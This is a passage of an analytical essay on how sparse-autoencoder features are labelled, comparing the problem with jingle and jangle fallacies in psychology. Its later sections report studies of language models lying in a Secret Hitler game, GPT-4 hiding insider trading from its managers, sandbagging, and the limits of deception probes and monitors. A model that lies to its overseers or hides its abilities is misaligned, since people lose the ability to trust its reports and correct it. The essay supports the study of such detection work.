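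McCann also argues that there are too few short labels for all the features, which is doubtful. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences. If only one in 10,000 made sense, there would still be over 12 million labels, more than enough for the 1.28 million Gemma features. Labels more likely repeat because people favor familiar categories, and language models may well do the same.

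Some indirect evidence suggests that many labels recur from layer to layer. EleutherAI, the research group behind the 2024 procedure, reported that machine-written labels resemble human ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used machine-written labels to compare autoencoders and found that autoencoders from neighbouring layers were highly similar. This finding doesn't show how many features share a label. Counting them would require comparing labels by meaning, as Wulff and Mata did with the names of personality scales, and setting a cut-off for when two labels are the same.

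### What detection scoring misses

Suppose one feature fires on contracts, another fires on court judgments, and both are labeled "legal language". In a detection test of the first feature, the judge sees contracts mixed with random passages, such as recipes and match reports. It picks out the contracts easily, so the label scores close to 1.00. The label does equally well in the second feature's test. The scores don't show that the features differ, because the judge doesn't have to tell a contract from a court judgment in either test.

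McCann also gives a formal proof that detection scores cannot reveal shared labels. If two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test passages, their detection scores must be equal, because the score depends on nothing else. The proof is correct, but it covers the least worrying case, since the same label may well be right for both features. The contract and judgment features fire on different passages, so the proof doesn't apply to them, and their scores could differ. Both scores can still be high, however, which is the main weakness of detection scoring.

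Detection scoring can also penalize some labels that are too broad. Most passages of 32 tokens contain a plural noun. If a feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, a judge given only the label "plural nouns" will predict that it fires on most of the random passages, which will lower the score. McCann's hypothetical example gives a "plural nouns" label a detection score of .95, which is probably too high for a test on whole passages.

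An overly broad label is more likely to go undetected if its subject is rare. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that Neuronpedia labeled as web development instructions. The feature responds to code in one programming language, Dart, and did not fire on any of the new texts that a model wrote to fit that label. The label could still have scored well in an ordinary detection test, because few random passages are about web development.

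A dictionary with many duplicate features may also do well. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found duplicate features in a new kind of autoencoder and suggested that they might be easier for a judge to detect but also more likely to produce false alarms.

One remedy is to use harder negative passages. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* tests labels against sentences similar to those on which the feature fires. This penalises overly broad labels, but it does not check whether the same label also fits another feature.

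### Comparing a feature with its neighbours

McCann's discrimination score does check this. To find a feature's neighbours, he divides the number of passages on which it and another feature both fire by the number on which at least one of them does. If both fire on 30 passages and at least one fires on 40, the result is .75. He then takes the features with the highest values, for example the top eight, as the neighbours.

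For each neighbour, the test uses several pairs of passages. In each pair, the original feature fires only on the first passage and the neighbour only on the second. The judge sees the original feature's label and estimates how likely the feature is to fire on each passage. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the first passage the higher probability. Four pairs for each of eight neighbours make 32 comparisons, which McCann estimates would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score.

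In the legal example, each pair is a contract and a court judgment. The label "legal language" gives the judge no reason to prefer either, so it scores about .50, while "contracts" would score close to 1.00.

McCann has not run this test on any real features, and its results may be hard to interpret. Two features that fire on exactly the same passages provide no pairs. Near-duplicates provide a few, but these may be passages on which one feature is barely active and the other falls just short of firing, a difference no label could predict. A score of .50 can therefore mean either that the label is too broad, which a better label would fix, or that the dictionary contains almost the same feature twice, which no label can fix.

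McCann also suggests an easier correction, dividing each detection score by the number of features with the same label. A "plural nouns" feature with a score of .95 would drop to .009. The correction penalises accurate labels on related features as heavily as misleading ones, and anyone could avoid the penalty by adding a different meaningless word to each label.

### When a shared label misleads

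Features can share a label without harm when the label serves as a category. Marks and colleagues labelled the features in their circuits and then grouped them by function, such as those that detect whether a noun is plural and those that promote a particular verb form. Unique labels would have made the grouping harder.

Their work on the profession classifier shows how useful a category can be. They had trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They examined the 67 features in its Pythia circuit, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and switched them off. On biographies balanced for gender, its accuracy at identifying professions rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. They only had to know which features concerned gender, so it would not have mattered if ten of those features shared the label "she".

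The label becomes misleading when someone treats it as the name of a single feature. Suppose a paper reports that "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb". The researchers tested a particular feature, but a reader who looks up "plural nouns" may find a different one, such as the one that fires in algebra, and assume that switching it off would change the verb. This is a jingle fallacy, the same mistake as expecting a better score on a stop-signal task to bring the benefits associated with self-control questionnaires. McCann recommends reading such sentences as claims about one of the features with that label.

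Researchers can prevent this error by giving the feature's exact location as well as its label. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, identifies each labelled feature by its model, autoencoder and index number. It describes the labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

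## One concept spread over several features and labels

The jangle fallacy can also occur with network features because several features with different labels can represent the same concept, or parts of it. The number of features that represent a concept depends on the size of the dictionary.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of one broad feature in a smaller dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount an early example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fired on base64, a way of writing files such as images as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features covered this text. One fired on the letters, one on the digits, and one on strings that encode plain text.

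All three features could have accurate labels. But a researcher who switches off only the digit feature and finds that the model still recognises base64 has tested only part of the concept.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler split in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect splits, they train a classifier to recognise a concept from one feature, then from two. If the second feature clearly improves the classifier, the concept has probably split. They don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to find and the finer distinction is useful for some questions.

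Splits are a bigger problem when concepts combine. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A six-feature dictionary can have one feature for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two features, while a nine-feature dictionary can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

The training penalty, which rises with the sum of feature strengths, is lower for the nine combined features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. With separate features, the strengths for a blue square add up to 2. A single "blue square" feature points halfway between the two directions and rebuilds the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The larger dictionary then has no feature for "blue", so anyone looking for one would have to find "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle"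 and realise that they belong together.

### Whether a dictionary can contain basic units

Some researchers had hoped that a dictionary of the right size would be a single, complete list of the model's indivisible features. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

One test of completeness is to insert features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the rebuilt activations come closer to the originals, the new feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If they move further away, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the new feature duplicates it. The feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary predicted the outcome well. In GPT-2, features with a similarity below .70 tended to improve the reconstruction, while those above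 .70 tended to worsen it.

By this measure, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature dictionary were missing from the dictionary half its size. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of only about .30. Inserting all the missing features reduced the squared error by almost 10 per cent. The other 879 features largely repeated information that the smaller dictionary already had. The error was still falling at 98,304 features, so even a dictionary that large showed no sign of being complete.

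To test whether features divide further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The components of an "Albert Einstein" feature included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini used the labels of a feature's components to pick that feature's label from five options. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

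Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and that researchers should pick the size that suits their task. Their evidence that the sets are incomplete is stronger than their evidence that the features are divisible. The components accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the feature directions, and a direction may still stand for one concept, such as Einstein, even if a program can write it as a sum.

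The list of features isn't unique either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two training runs of a 131,000-feature dictionary on Llama 3 8B, with different random starting values, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Leask and colleagues found far more agreement in GPT-2, where 94 per cent of features had a counterpart with a similarity above .70 in another dictionary of the same size. Their method let several features match the same counterpart, which may explain part of the gap.

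*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that training runs often share fewer than half their features. Common features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary. Two teams studying the same model could therefore publish different lists of labels even if they had discovered the same things about it.

### Feature absorption

After an ordinary split, the narrow features together still cover the concept, usually under recognisable labels. Absorption is harder to spot because a general feature remains but does not activate on some cases it should cover, where a more specific feature activates instead.

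Chanin and colleagues' main example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seems to deserve the label "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", which instead activates a different feature that fires on variants of that word.

Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations to find the direction that represents starting with S. The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only .12 with that direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the direction as the general feature does. When the model had to name the word's first letter, switching off the "short" feature affected the answer far more than switching off any other feature. The effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the "short" feature's direction.

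As with the blue square, the sparsity penalty causes this. Since "short" always starts with S, one feature that combines the two directions incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one fired.

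Absorption makes the label "starts with S" too broad, because the feature does not cover every such word, and the label "short" too narrow, because that feature also carries information about spelling. A researcher who collects every feature related to first letters would probably overlook the one labelled "short". Detection scoring is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a label can be wrong about one word and still predict nearly all the other cases.

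Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They counted only cases where the general feature was completely inactive and one specific feature had by far the largest effect, so their rates are probably too low. But they studied only first letters, where the right answer is always known, so it is unclear how often absorption affects broader concepts.

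### When two features are one thing

Researchers can compare two differently labelled features by their directions, by the texts that activate them, or by how changing each one affects the output. These criteria can give different answers about whether the features represent the same concept.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two features from a dictionary for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of .74, above the .70 that Zhang and Wang use to identify redundant features. But in a sample of text, one fired 316 times and the other 57 times. They fired together at only 7 of the 366 positions where either fired, or 2 per cent.

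Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations at the end of 18 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary", where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by similar amounts. The two features look like one when judged by direction or effect, but their firing clearly distinguishes them.

The evidence about effects is limited because it concerns a single word, which Zhang and Wang chose after exploring the data. Similar directions also partly explain the similar effects, since adding two nearly parallel vectors to the same activations gives nearly the same result. The main conflict is therefore between the evidence from the features' directions and the evidence from their firing.

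Zhang and Wang measured how common this conflict is. They compared pairs of features with similar directions (.70 or above) and pairs with dissimilar directions (below .30), matched for how often the features fired:

| Where the two features fire | Similar directions | Dissimilar directions |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly the same positions** | 27% | 2% |
| **One mostly within the other** | 16% | 1% |
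| **Partly overlapping positions** | 35% | 17% |
| **Almost entirely separate positions** | 22% | 80% |

Only about a quarter of the feature pairs with similar directions are duplicates in the sense that they fire on nearly the same text. The 2 per cent in the other column fire together but add different things to the activations, as expected of two properties that usually occur together.

The training penalty helps explain the pairs that fire separately. An autoencoder can reduce the penalty by merging two features that always fire together, but not by merging features that fire at different times, because only one of those is active at a time. But the penalty evidently doesn't remove every duplicate, or the 27 per cent would be much lower.

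Whether to treat two features as the same depends on the purpose. Someone monitoring a model for a concept needs to know when each feature fires, so she should treat the features for "the" and for possessives as different. They may be interchangeable for steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs.

Features with similar directions are especially common among those that account for the most activity. Zhang and Wang ranked the features in hundreds of autoencoders by their average share of the total activity. In the typical autoencoder, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-parallel partners as the average feature.

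### The case for separate labels

Zhang and Wang consider it a flaw when similar directions activate in different contexts, and they call this sharding. The opposing view is that the narrower features reflect real distinctions and deserve their own labels.

Some of Zhang and Wang's evidence supports the opposing view. They had GPT-5.6 Sol compare passages for pairs of features that had similar directions but fired separately, without telling it anything about the directions. It twice identified the features as subclasses of one category in 16 per cent of these pairs, compared with 3 per cent of pairs with dissimilar directions. About half of the similar pairs had too few clear passages to judge, and among the rest, the share identified as subclasses was about a third.

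In one of these pairs, the first feature fires on "they" and the second on "he" and "she". Their directions have a similarity of .76, but the two features never fired on the same token. Merging them under the label "third-person pronouns" would hide the difference between singular and plural, which the model needs in order to choose a verb.

However, the model may not represent every distinction found in the text. In the example of the coloured shapes, the model represents colour and shape separately, and the "blue square" feature exists only because it lowers the penalty. The label "blue square" would describe perfectly when the feature fires but would still mislead readers about how the model represents coloured shapes.

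Even when the distinction is real, the features may be closely related, just as grit can be a facet of conscientiousness rather than a separate trait. Labels such as "third-person pronoun, plural" and "third-person pronoun, singular" would show both how the features are related and how they differ.

### How often labels disagree

One feature can also receive different labels. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled the same features repeatedly and compared the embeddings of the labels. When a language model was given a new random set of passages each time, the average cosine similarity between labels for the same feature was .89 for features from Pythia-160M and .88 for features from Apertus-8B. When two different language models labelled the features from the same passages, the averages were .85 and .84.

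As with questionnaire items, however, labels can have a high similarity score and still differ in meaning. One Apertus feature received labels about headings, physical properties, the attribution of statements, and assembly code when the passages came from four different collections of text. Their average similarity was also .84. Two labelling models may therefore disagree more than the averages suggest.

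New passages seem to change labels less. Across five sets of passages, the labels for another Apertus feature shifted between proper nouns, biographical information and technical terms, with an average similarity of .87. A Pythia feature for algebra got almost the same label every time, with an average similarity of .96.

*DECODE* scores how well three models' labels for each feature agree by splitting the labels into phrases and grouping the phrases by meaning. A feature scores 1 only if every phrase belongs to a group and every group includes phrases from all three models.

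There is less evidence on how often near-duplicate features have unrelated labels. Zhang and Wang compared 95,206 pairs of features from 136 autoencoders and found a rank correlation of .42 between the similarity of the directions and the similarity of the labels. Features with similar directions tend to have similar labels, but there are many exceptions.

Jangle is less well documented in networks than jingle. McCann has at least counted shared labels, but nobody appears to have counted near-duplicate features with unrelated labels. Pairs that fire on nearly the same positions would be a good place to start such a count, because any difference between their labels can hardly come from the text on which they fire.

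## Features labelled "deception"

A feature labelled "deception" might be active when a text is about deception or when the model itself is lying. Automated labelling can't easily distinguish these cases, because the labels are usually based on ordinary text that the model was reading, such as news reports and fiction, which doesn't include lies told by the model.

The table gives an example of each combination. A feature that tracks the topic would fire in both cells of the top row, and one that tracks the act would fire in both cells of the right-hand column.

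| | The model is honest | The model is lying |
|---|---|---|
| **Text about deception** | An accurate summary of a fraud trial | A false summary of a fraud trial |
| **Text about something else** | The correct time of a train | A false time for the train |

Anyone monitoring a model for lies needs the lower right cell most, because a liar seldom mentions lying.

### Lies that left the features inactive

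*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler to produce a clear-cut lie. The model, secretly the Fascist Leader, receives a transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth. Its side wins if the other players elect it President. They have just nominated it, and two of them ask directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new President can pardon offenders.

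All 38 models lied at least once. This was more likely for models given more trials, and the number of trials ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies one time in ten has a 96 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. The prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the result doesn't show how often models lie without such encouragement. Still, the game reliably produces lies, which a test of the features requires.

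DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined features of Gemma 2, one of the models that had lied, by searching the machine-written labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

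The evidence about features therefore comes from one model, not 38. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report how many transcripts they examined, or whether Gemma had written the speeches in them. They also used examples from an earlier study in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its insider trading from its managers. In those examples Gemma was only reading another model's lie, so a feature that tracked Gemma's own lying would not be expected to fire.

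The secrecy feature may not detect lies any better. Every player in the game has a hidden role, so the feature might fire just as strongly when a player confesses. The published results include no comparison with honest speeches.

The results also don't prove that the inactive features track the topic of deception. The full rules of the game discuss deception and lying at some length, so a general topic feature should have fired on the rules even if it was inactive during the speech. The paper doesn't report activations on the rules and the speech separately. The features may respond to something narrower than their labels suggest, such as betrayal in fiction.

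DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering, this time in Llama 3.3 70B, with a labelled dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire. They replaced the political parties with Snails and Slugs, made the model the leader of the Slugs, and adjusted more than 100 features, many of them labelled as deception or dishonesty. The model generally still claimed to be a Snail. But when they turned down a feature labelled as bananas, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

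One would expect this contrast if the features track topics. Turning down a topic's feature can stop a model from talking about that topic, but the model can lie about being a Snail without talking about deception.

An appendix lists some exceptions. Fully suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the model became barely coherent. Strengthening "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise produced no lies. Strengthening "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, an effect its label doesn't suggest. The paper gives no rates for these effects, so it's hard to say how often a search by label would miss a useful feature.

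### Claims of consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used Goodfire's features for the same Llama model to study whether it is sincere when it claims to be conscious. They told the model to focus on its own focusing, feed its output back into its input, and avoid abstract, third-person explanations. After it replied, they asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly.

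Each trial weakened or strengthened two to four features labelled as deception or role-play. The model's answer was yes in 96 per cent of the 50 trials with the features weakened and in 16 per cent of the 50 with them strengthened.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were acting when it claimed to be conscious, strengthening the role-play features should have made such claims more common. It made them rarer, so they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They do not claim that the model is conscious. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution titled its episode about the research *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*, a conclusion that follows only if the features do what their labels suggest.

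To test whether the features affect honesty in general, Berg and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model answered 44 per cent truthfully with the features weakened and 20 per cent with them strengthened. They compared these scores only with each other, not with the unmodified model's, so the whole gap could come from strengthening the features making the answers worse. TruthfulQA also measures whether answers are correct, not whether they are honest, so a model that has learned a misconception gets the same score as one that lies.

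They also repeated the steering with three other prompts: one asked for a history of the Roman Empire, one asked for ideas about consciousness, and one went straight to the final question. The model never claimed to have experiences, whether the features were weak or strong. They conclude that the effect depends on the model attending to itself. But if the features cause the model to lie about its experiences, one might expect weakening them to change its answers after the other prompts too. Berg and colleagues could reply that the model has experiences only while it attends to itself, but the experiment can't test that. A simpler possibility is that the self-focus prompt had already discouraged the third-person explanations that models often give when they deny being conscious.

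Another worry is that weakening the features might undo safety training, which teaches many models to deny being conscious. To test this, Berg and colleagues steered the same features while prompting for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, and saw no systematic effect. This is evidence against a general loosening of safety training, but it doesn't rule out a narrower effect on the trained denials. Berg and colleagues accept that some interference with training remains possible. Toxicity did rise on a five-point scale, from 1.00 with the features weakened to 2.05 with them strengthened, so the features seem to affect more than honesty.

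Berg and colleagues report no test with unrelated features, which is the biggest gap in their study. Steering can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to a feature's label. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by comparing its chosen features with random groups of the same size. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* also used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B, to try to restore abilities that a model was deliberately hiding. Features related to deception and similar subjects worked only slightly better than unrelated ones, and the results were mixed.

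### What else the features might do

Berg and colleagues also steered six features one at a time. In data published with Berg and colleagues' online summary, the unsteered model said yes 30 per cent of the time. The table combines the three strongest settings in each direction, which gives 30 runs per figure:

| Feature label | "Yes" when weakened | "Yes" when strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature** | 100% | 3% |
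| **Characters pretending or feigning behavior** | 87% | 27% |
| **The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona** | 83% | 17% |
| **Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions** | 80% | 0% |
| **Acts of deception and dishonesty** | 70% | 20% |
| **Tactical deception and misdirection methods** | 63% | 13% |

Weakening the three features about role-play and pretending produced a yes in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 71 per cent for the three about deception. The samples are small, but if dishonesty were what mattered, weakening the deception features should have had the larger effect.

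The feature with the largest effect is the hardest to reconcile with its label. If strengthening it made the model conceal its artificial nature, the model should have been less willing to call itself a machine. Instead it almost always denied being conscious, and Berg and colleagues' examples of denials under strengthened features are full of phrases such as "I am a program". One explanation is that the feature tracks talk about being an AI, which is common in instructions telling a chatbot not to admit that it is one. Strengthening the feature would then produce more of this talk, along with the usual denial of being conscious.

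The topic of pretence could have a similar effect. When the features were strengthened, the model called itself a machine designed to maintain "the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication". A feature that makes a model talk about illusions and fakes would lead it to describe its awareness as fake, whether or not it was being honest. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the published answers at least as well as the idea that the features control lying.

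Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, favours a possibility that Berg and colleagues also raise, that a model may describe experiences because it learned from people's descriptions of theirs, without representing its own descriptions as a performance. Features for deception would then be unrelated to whether those descriptions are true.

Šekrst also traced where denials of consciousness come from in OLMo 2, a small model whose developers published its training stages. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in the web text used for the first stage, and roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues used later. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst concludes that neither answer is evidence about what the model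 experiences, because training produced both. The same doubt applies to any answer that training has shaped, although her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and larger ones might behave differently.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In their game, Llama lied about its team both when the feature was fully suppressed and when it was fully strengthened. If the feature controlled honesty in general, suppressing it should have made the lie less likely. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, because DeLeeuw and colleagues used more extreme settings and told the model to win at all costs. Even so, the game tests lying more directly, because the experimenters knew which team the model was on, whereas nobody knows the right answer to the question about consciousness. Nobody appears to have published a replication of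 Berg and colleagues' steering experiment.

### Whether "deception" is one thing

The argument so far depends on a model having some internal state that deserves the label "deception", but lies could have too little in common for one feature to track them all. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe learns from examples of lies and honest answers, so it doesn't depend on anyone having labelled a feature correctly.

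They first trained the probes on fabrications, meaning direct factual lies, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. One type of probe reads the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. For comparison, they trained the same type of probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. As in detection scoring, .50 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect. These are the results for Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, at about two thirds of its depth:

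| What the model lies about | Trained on fabrications | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Itself, such as whether it is human** | .55 | 1.00 |
| **Knowing the user's gender** | .29 | 1.00 |
| **Answers to multiple-choice questions, in a harmful context** | .44 | .82 |
| **Knowing how to do something hazardous** | .12 | .95 |

A score of .12 is worse than guessing. The probe ranked the lie below the honest answer 88 per cent of the time, so reversing its rankings would have made it a fairly good detector. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

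The probe may instead have learned something incidental. If the lies it was trained on tended to be more elaborate than the honest answers, it could classify a brief denial as honest. The high scores in the right-hand column have the same problem, because a probe trained on one kind of lie can rely on any difference in wording between the lies and honest answers in that set. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their training and test data probably contributed to the reversals.

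Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on omissions, exaggerations, and a mixture of both with fabrications, but this didn't solve the problem. With activations from an earlier layer, exaggerations were the best training data for lies about the model itself, fabrications for the multiple-choice answers, and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. For the lies about gender, a probe trained without any of these examples did best. The full mixture was never the best. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, but the differences give little support to the idea that more varied examples would reveal a single signal.

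Probes for truth have a related problem. According to Moustafa and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a probe for true and false statements often fails when the wording changes from affirmative to negative. "The sky is green" and "the sky is not blue" are both false, but a probe can confuse falsehood with the word "not". Bürger and colleagues used one direction for truth and another for whether the statement is negated, which carried over better between datasets.

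Moustafa and colleagues tried a version of that method on several kinds of lie. At the same depth, it scored .80 for lies about the model itself and .61 for lies about gender, but only .32 for the multiple-choice answers and .15 for denials of hazardous knowledge. The ordinary probe's scores were similar, at .84, .56, .31 and .13. Separating truth from negation helps when the phrasing changes, but does little when the kind of lie changes. A direction labelled "truth" on the basis of simple factual statements may not show whether a model is telling the truth about itself.

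Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports much better agreement. Probes trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probes might have detected only the invitation, as Nyoma acknowledges. When Nyoma changed both the model and the method of eliciting lies, the average score fell to .82. That is still well above chance and is the best evidence here that different lies share something. However, the model was still giving false answers on request, so these lies are more alike than the four kinds in the table above.

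Researchers can also apply the word "deception" too readily to a model's behaviour. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), a model advised another player which of two options to choose. When allowed to explain itself, it said one outcome was better for it, even on items where both gave it the same payoff. The paper attributes this to a habit of treating the game as a contest, not to calculated deception. A probe trained with such statements labelled as "lies" would learn to detect a mistake about payoffs.

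### Detectors trained on examples

Even if the labels are wrong, the model may still contain a usable signal that it is lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested features they found by searching the labels. A feature with an unrelated label, or a combination of many features, could have distinguished the lies from honest answers.

Moustafa and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared probes trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes trained on its 131,072 sparse autoencoder features. When trained and tested on the same kind of lie, both types of probe scored between .61 and .92, and their scores differed by at most .03 on each of the four kinds. So the autoencoder had kept nearly all the information that the probes could use. A probe can draw that information from many features at once without any of them being named.

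DeLeeuw and colleagues make a similar argument from a second experiment, but their evidence is weaker. They gave 149 prompts to a version of Llama, each offering it a chance to trade on inside information. Plots of the unlabelled feature activations separated the cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. But making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The features that differed most, according to the labels available for a smaller Llama, concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The plots may mainly reflect the difference between a trade order and a refusal.

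Nyoma tried to distinguish lying from being wrong, which is a harder problem. He trained one GPT-2 model to answer questions correctly unless a trigger word appeared, in which case it gave a wrong answer. He trained another to give the same wrong answers without ever learning the right ones. The first model's activations were more complex when it lied, meaning that a few directions captured less of them. The share they missed was more than twice that of the second model, although the answers were identical. Only the first model's prompts contained the trigger word, which might account for part of the difference. The design is still a better test of lying than TruthfulQA, because it includes a model that gives wrong answers but never learned the right ones.

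A signal that can be read from a model's activations can't always be used to control the model. When Nyoma subtracted the direction associated with lying from a model's activations, this didn't turn any of eight lies into the truth, and adding the direction to honest runs produced incoherent text. So the failure of steering in the snail game doesn't prove that Llama had no internal sign of its lie.

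*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that suppression steering in Llama 3.1 70B turned some fabricated answers into honest ones, far more often than random steering did. The estimates are imprecise, and another language model judged which answers were honest. That model sometimes labelled an answer an omission only because it left out details the user didn't need, so even the examples used to study lying can be mislabelled.

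Trained probes avoid the labels on individual features, but the probes themselves still need names. Two probes could both be called "deception detectors" even if one was trained on invented facts and the other on denials of hazardous knowledge. The scores from Mistral suggest that the first might rank such denials as more honest than the truth. Treating the two probes as interchangeable would be a jingle fallacy, like assuming that a Stroop task and a questionnaire both measure self-control. Moustafa and colleagues suggest training a separate probe for each kind of situation, with another component to choose among them. Each probe could then be named after the kind of lie it was trained on.

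## Letters and coined words in place of everyday names

"Grit", "self-control" and "deception" had everyday meanings before researchers used them to name scales or features, and readers still understand them in those senses. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by choosing names that have no existing meaning. Psychologists have used letters, numbers and invented words since the early twentieth century, and in 2025 researchers began teaching invented words to language models.

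### Spearman's letter and Cattell's vocabulary

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject or test tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a general factor, which he called g. He avoided "intelligence" because he thought people used the word in so many ways that it no longer meant anything. In his 1927 book on human abilities, he defined g by the calculation that produces it and left open whether g was what people call intelligence.

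Later psychologists mostly treated the question as settled, and much of the literature now uses "g" and "general intelligence" as synonyms. Many psychologists also treat g as a cause. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2023) introduces g as a summary of the fact that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on the rest, and in the same sentence suggests that all cognitive abilities share some causes. That may be true, but Spearman's calculation doesn't establish it.

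Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, invented words for many of the factors in his personality questionnaire, the 16PF. According to the teaching website Special Education Notes, socially bold people are high in "parmia", and shy people have its opposite, "threctia". Sensitive, tender-minded people are high in "premsia", and unsentimental people have "harria".

Cattell made these arbitrary-looking words by shortening phrases. "Parmia" comes from "parasympathetic immunity", his idea that bold people have a nervous system that reacts little to threats. "Premsia" comes from "protected emotional sensitivity", which suggests a sheltered upbringing. Some of the names therefore contain guesses about causes. If the guess about the nervous system is wrong, "parmia" is a worse name than "boldness", because it contains a mistaken explanation that most readers can't see.

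Cattell also gave his factors letters, which were more informative. According to Illinois State University's *Cattell's trait theory of personality*, the letters missing from his sequence belonged to factors that later research did not find stable. Factors Q1 to Q4 appeared only when people described themselves, not when others rated them. A reader who knows the system can therefore tell from the letter Q what kind of evidence a factor rests on, which an everyday name like "sensitivity" does not indicate.

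But there are few letters to choose from. Cattell's G is the tendency to follow rules, while Spearman's g is general intelligence, and the two labels differ only in capitalization. Cattell also proposed a "Universal Index" that gave each factor a number, so that researchers could refer to a factor before they agreed on what it was. The supply of numbers is unlimited, but researchers still have to decide whether a factor in a new study is number 20 again or a new one. If they get this wrong, the number creates a jingle or a jangle just as a word would.

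Plain names have replaced the coined words in everyday use. The current questionnaire calls parmia "Social Boldness" and premsia "Sensitivity", and the older words appear mainly in brackets. Cattell still confused a calculation with a trait despite using unfamiliar words. Bay Path University's *Cattell*, an open textbook chapter, notes that he often used "factor" and "source trait" interchangeably, although a source trait is supposed to be a fundamental part of someone's personality.

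### How researchers extract p

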